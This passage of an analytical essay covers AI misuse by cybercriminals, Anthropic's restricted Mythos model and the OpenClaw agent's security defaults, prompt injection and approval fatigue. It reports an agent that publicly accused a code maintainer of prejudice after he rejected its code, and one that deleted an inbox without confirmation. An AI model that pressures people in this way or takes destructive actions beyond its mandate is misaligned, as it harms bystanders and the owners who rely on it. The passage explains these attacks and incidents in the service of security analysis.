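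The cases show what capable attackers can do, but not how common such attacks are. A company chooses which cases to publish, rarely releases the data behind them, and sees only the misuse it detects among its own users. Hughes and colleagues also warn that companies selling security have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major trend. An AI company's incentives are more mixed, because a report of a crime shows that its product is powerful and its investigators are good, but also that its safeguards failed.

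The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes attackers who used AI for several ordinary tasks at once, such as correcting code and writing posts, much as forum members did. Hughes and colleagues note that even the group in Anthropic's espionage case mainly automated existing tools to work on a larger scale, and cite a rebuttal suggesting that many of the group's attempts failed. By the end of 2025, AI seems to have helped a few skilled groups substantially and most forum members only a little. The evidence does not show how many skilled groups there were.

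### Claude Mythos Preview

The forum study ended four months before Anthropic announced a model that it considered much better at hacking than its predecessors. In April 2026 the company decided not to put this model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

The ability to find flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, but repairing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. The software's maker has to write and test a fix, and then customers have to install it, while an attacker needs only one customer who has not done so. If both sides got a much better model on the same day, attackers might have the advantage for a while. Giving the model to defenders first lets them repair some flaws before attackers can use it to look for them.

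On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards redirected some requests to a weaker model. The strictest restriction on this class of model was brief, but the default that replaced it affected every customer.

Criminals influenced these decisions without having used the model, because Anthropic acted on what it expected them to do. Early users who influence a firm by buying its product, building tools for it, showing what they want or causing a scandal have to use the product first, as the 4chan members did with ElevenLabs. Anthropic gave the model's hacking ability as its reason for the restriction, which is fairly direct evidence that expected misuse changed the default. It is much harder to judge whether the restriction was necessary.

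The threat may have been exaggerated. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account on the forums of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw. But their evidence covers earlier models, and open forums reveal little about the skilled groups best able to exploit a stronger one.

An earlier warning about a language model proved too strong. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 was a far weaker model, and Anthropic had already caught attackers using Claude.

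A company may also benefit from calling its product dangerous. Before Mythos appeared, Hughes and colleagues argued that alarming claims about AI risk attract investors and encourage rules that only large companies can meet. But Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model, so publicity alone is not a convincing explanation.

The objection about unequal access is harder to answer. An organisation outside Project Glasswing may have had software flaws that the model could find, but it could not use the model to look for them. A private company decided who counted as a defender, and it is less likely to notice a small firm or a volunteer who maintains free software than a large corporation. The programme could still help outsiders indirectly, because a fix to a widely used program benefits everyone who installs it, but this would not help with software that only one hospital or town council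 uses.

The safeguards on Fable 5 reduced this inequality but created another problem. A request to test a system for weaknesses can look the same whether it comes from the system's owner or a thief, so a filter strict enough to hinder the thief will sometimes weaken the answer the owner gets too.

There is good reason to act early on hacking, even when the forecast is uncertain, because a successful attack on a hospital's computers could endanger patients before anyone changed a setting. With voice cloning, the clips that prompted ElevenLabs to change its tool were mostly offensive, and the company could make the change within days. Waiting for abuse would have produced better evidence about the hacking threat, as it did for voice cloning. After an early restriction, a low number of attacks would be hard to interpret, because either the restriction worked or criminals would not have done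 much with the model anyway.

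## Hobbyists who gave AI agents control of their computers

Members of the cybercrime forums hardly discussed handing their work to AI agents, which act on software, files or accounts to carry out tasks. Law-abiding hobbyists were much more willing to use agents. In early 2026, many installed OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model read a user's messages, change files and run commands on the user's computer. Installing it was usually legal and carried little stigma, but the risk was far greater than most people would accept.

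### OpenClaw's growth and defaults

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version of the AI agent OpenClaw as a hobby project in November 2025. He later called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and settled on OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. A user sends the agent a request through a messaging app. The agent passes the request to a language model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's models, and carries out the steps the model chooses. Users also share "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular tasks, on a site called ClawHub.

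OpenClaw's code collected more than 85,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), and had 247,000 by early March. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. In the summer, OpenClaw's new non-profit foundation claimed that 4.5 million new agents were appearing every week. That is not a count of users, because one person can run several agents.

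Like von Hippel's lead users, many of these people built what they needed. Version 2.0, released in August, had 933 contributors, 569 of them first-timers by OpenClaw's count. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainer Vincent Koc estimates that non-developers used an agent to write a good proportion of the first-time contributions the project accepted. Another maintainer had warned on Discord that the program was far too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line.

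The maintainers openly acknowledged the danger in OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a documentation page from 12 January, which warned that giving an agent this much access was "spicy" and that no set-up was perfectly secure. By April, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, running commands on the user's computer without asking was "now the default host behavior". The word "now" suggests, but does not prove, that an earlier default was stricter. In May the maintainers called the default "intentional UX" (a deliberate choice about the user's experience) and "not a vulnerability by itself".

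OpenClaw's other defaults are more cautious. On an ordinary computer, it accepts connections only from that computer, and on most messaging apps, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. The defaults keep strangers from giving the agent orders directly but rely on the agent to behave well once its owner gives it a task.

### Security failures

Strangers can also manipulate an agent through a prompt injection attack, in which they hide instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. An agent that uses its owner's browser may already be logged in to the owner's bank or work accounts, so the attacker does not need a password.

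OpenClaw also had ordinary software flaws. Versions before 29 January took the address of a control server from a web link and connected to it without asking the user, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). The skills were another weak point. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites an evaluation that found vulnerabilities in about 26 per cent of community-contributed tools, and the security company Koi documented a campaign to spread malicious ones.

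Some agents caused trouble for people who had never installed one. In February 2026 a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from what appeared to be an OpenClaw agent. As Willison recounts, the agent replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused the volunteer of prejudice.

Microsoft's security team advised people to run OpenClaw only on a separate virtual machine and to keep it away from their main work or personal accounts. *ASTELD* (2026), a study of how to classify agents, reviewed this and similar advice from other companies and concluded that the problems were "structural, not incidental". The companies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since they were judging the same widely reported incidents and most of them sell security products. But the conclusion is sound, because an agent that reads strangers' text and can also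 run commands is exposed to prompt injection even if its code has no bugs.

Steinberger thought many of the warnings were exaggerated. OpenClaw had received 1,309 security reports by 30 April, and its maintainers had closed 746 of them as invalid, including 95 of the 109 reported as critical. But the maintainers decided what was valid, and under their rules a prompt injection does not usually count as a vulnerability unless it also gets past another control, such as an approval step. An owner could therefore lose files to a malicious email without the project considering it evidence of a vulnerability.

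He also objected to *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. The researchers had turned off safeguards and given the agents broad access to the computer, and he complained that they presented the results as what ordinary users get. His complaint is only partly fair. Disabling safeguards made the agents easier to attack, but OpenClaw's default settings also let an agent run commands without approval, and the sandbox, a restricted space that limits what a program can reach, is off until the user turns it on.

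### Three ways to clear an inbox

An agent can ask before each action, act freely inside a restricted space or act freely everywhere. Suppose someone wants to clear an inbox of 2,000 emails, and the agent picks 1,500 to delete, 15 of them by mistake. If the owner takes four seconds to approve each deletion, the job takes

1,500 × 4 seconds = 6,000 seconds = 100 minutes.

The other times in this table are rough guesses:

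| How the agent works | Owner's time | The 15 mistakes | A malicious email in the inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before each deletion | 100 minutes | The owner catches them if still paying attention | The owner can refuse whatever it makes the agent attempt |
| Can move emails to the bin, but cannot empty it, send anything or leave the mailbox | 15 minutes, mostly for setting limits and checking the bin | The owner can restore them | It can spoil the sorting, but the agent cannot pass anything on |
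| Acts freely everywhere | 1 minute | They may be permanent | It can lead the agent to other files and accounts |

The restricted space looks best here, but only because its limits apply to the mailbox. Many sandboxes protect the computer instead. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw, lets the agent write files in only two places and requires the owner's approval before the agent contacts an unlisted site, according to NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls*. Those limits would protect the owner's photographs, but not the emails if the owner had approved the mail server and given the agent full rights to the account.

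The agent can also ask for approval less often than in this example. If it writes one command that deletes all 1,500 emails, the owner sees a single request. That saves most of the 100 minutes, but the owner then has to understand the command or check a very long list.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* describes a real case in which an agent deleted a user's entire inbox without asking for confirmation. OpenClaw shortens long conversations because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text. In this case, the shortened version left out the safety instructions. A written instruction to ask first is therefore much weaker than a control outside the model, such as a mail account that does not let the agent delete anything.

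Requiring human approval does not guarantee safety either. The same survey cites tests in which OpenClaw resisted 17 per cent of attacks when nobody had to approve its actions, and 19 to 92 per cent, depending on the test, when someone did.

### How often people approve without looking

OpenClaw's maintainers say that approval fails in practice because requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, and after a few minutes users switch to "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without asking for approval. The maintainers gave no figures, so this is an informed impression.

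In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people who had used it around 750 times. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to keep using it. Programmers can also usually restore an earlier version of their code, which makes automatic approval safer for them than for someone sorting email.

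A month later Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93 per cent of permission requests. This suggests that asking every time takes up a lot of users' attention to stop a few actions. It does not show that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic introduced an "auto mode", in which another model checks actions instead of the user, and said that users' fatigue with approvals was one reason.

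OpenAI offers something similar in its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, and when it needs to do something outside, a second agent can review the request in place of the user. If the reviewer refuses, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user. The reviewer does not widen the sandbox, but it can make mistakes, and malicious text might mislead both agents.

OpenClaw copied its optional command-approval mode from OpenAI. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, which introduced the mode, acknowledges that OpenAI "already ships this pattern." Commands on an approved list run at once, a reviewing model can allow other low-risk commands one at a time, and uncertain ones go to the owner. The maintainers did not change the default.

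OpenAI and Anthropic had also let users choose whether to approve an agent's actions before OpenClaw existed. When OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April 2025, users could approve each step or let it work alone in one folder without network access. Claude Code already had an option to skip all permission requests. Risk-tolerant users probably influenced the newer modes, but the best evidence is about the companies' own customers, whose habits Anthropic measured and cited. There is no comparable evidence for OpenClaw's users.

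### What companies took from the project

OpenClaw had a clearer effect on which products companies built and whom they hired. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026 and promised to support the project (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to quickly become central to its products (The Decoder, *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*). Steinberger now runs a team there called Claw Labs and still makes the main technical decisions for OpenClaw. OpenAI was already building agents, so hiring him shows that it valued his work but not that he changed its plans.

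Microsoft is the best-documented case. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February. Around then, Omar Shahine, a long-serving employee, was using it in his spare time to build his family an assistant that eventually consisted of nine agents. He showed it to a group at the company and got a new job leading a project to bring OpenClaw to Microsoft's office software. A colleague, Jakob Werner, had separately built a desktop agent inspired by OpenClaw, and thousands of employees downloaded his agent within a couple of weeks.

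The result was Scout, which Microsoft announced in June as the first of its "Autopilots", agents that work continuously on a user's behalf (Smith, 2026, *With ‘Autopilots,’ Microsoft Delivers Enterprise-Grade AI Agents Tapping OpenClaw*). Scout contains OpenClaw code, so it descends directly from the hobby project. This account comes from Microsoft's own publication, and the company has reason to make the story attractive, but it would gain little by falsely crediting an outside hobby project. Microsoft already sold AI assistants and might well have made one that works continuously without OpenClaw. OpenClaw probably led Microsoft to make it sooner and determined what code it was built on.

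Microsoft and NVIDIA both took an agent that hobbyists had shown to be useful and removed much of the freedom the hobbyists had allowed it by default. Microsoft treats the environment Scout runs in as untrusted, checks every action against rules kept outside that environment, and gives a company's administrators control over the agent. At launch, only organisations in an early-access programme could use Scout, and they had to opt in. NVIDIA's NemoClaw adds restrictions in the same way.

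Companies also assigned their own staff to make OpenClaw safer. Tencent added full-time maintainers, and in *How I Accidentally Ended Up Helping Secure OpenClaw* (Jesse, 2026), an Atlassian security engineer describes how maintaining it became his entire job. Hobbyists lost some features because the maintainers tightened controls that mainly matter when several people share an agent. By mid-2026, business customers were shaping the hobbyists' program as well as being influenced by it.

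### Practices and rules by late 2026

OpenClaw kept its no-approval default when it moved from a hobby project to a foundation. In late November 2026 it still ran commands on the user's computer without asking unless the user chose otherwise, although commands inside a sandbox were off by default. Version 2.0 had made the program easier to install, so less experienced people were getting settings that suited its first users. Users who want to approve commands have better tools than in January. For example, permission to repeat a command now applies only in the folder where the user gave it, and users can see and cancel the standing permissions of recurring tasks.

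China's government made the rule that is easiest to trace to OpenClaw. In March 2026 it restricted the program's use at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing the risk of leaks and deleted data. The restrictions did not apply to other users, and several Chinese local governments announced support for businesses that build on OpenClaw.

The links to technical standards are weaker. In February MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, investigated OpenClaw incidents and matched them to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This gives defenders a common way to describe the attacks, and OpenClaw's maintainers now use it in their documentation, but it does not oblige anyone to change a default. In early January, weeks before most people had heard of OpenClaw, NIST, the American standards agency, asked for advice on securing AI agents, so the hobbyists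 cannot have prompted it. OpenClaw's foundation has convened its own councils on how agents should identify themselves and how companies should deploy them. The foundation's partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so any standard the councils produce will reflect those companies' needs as well as the hobbyists'.
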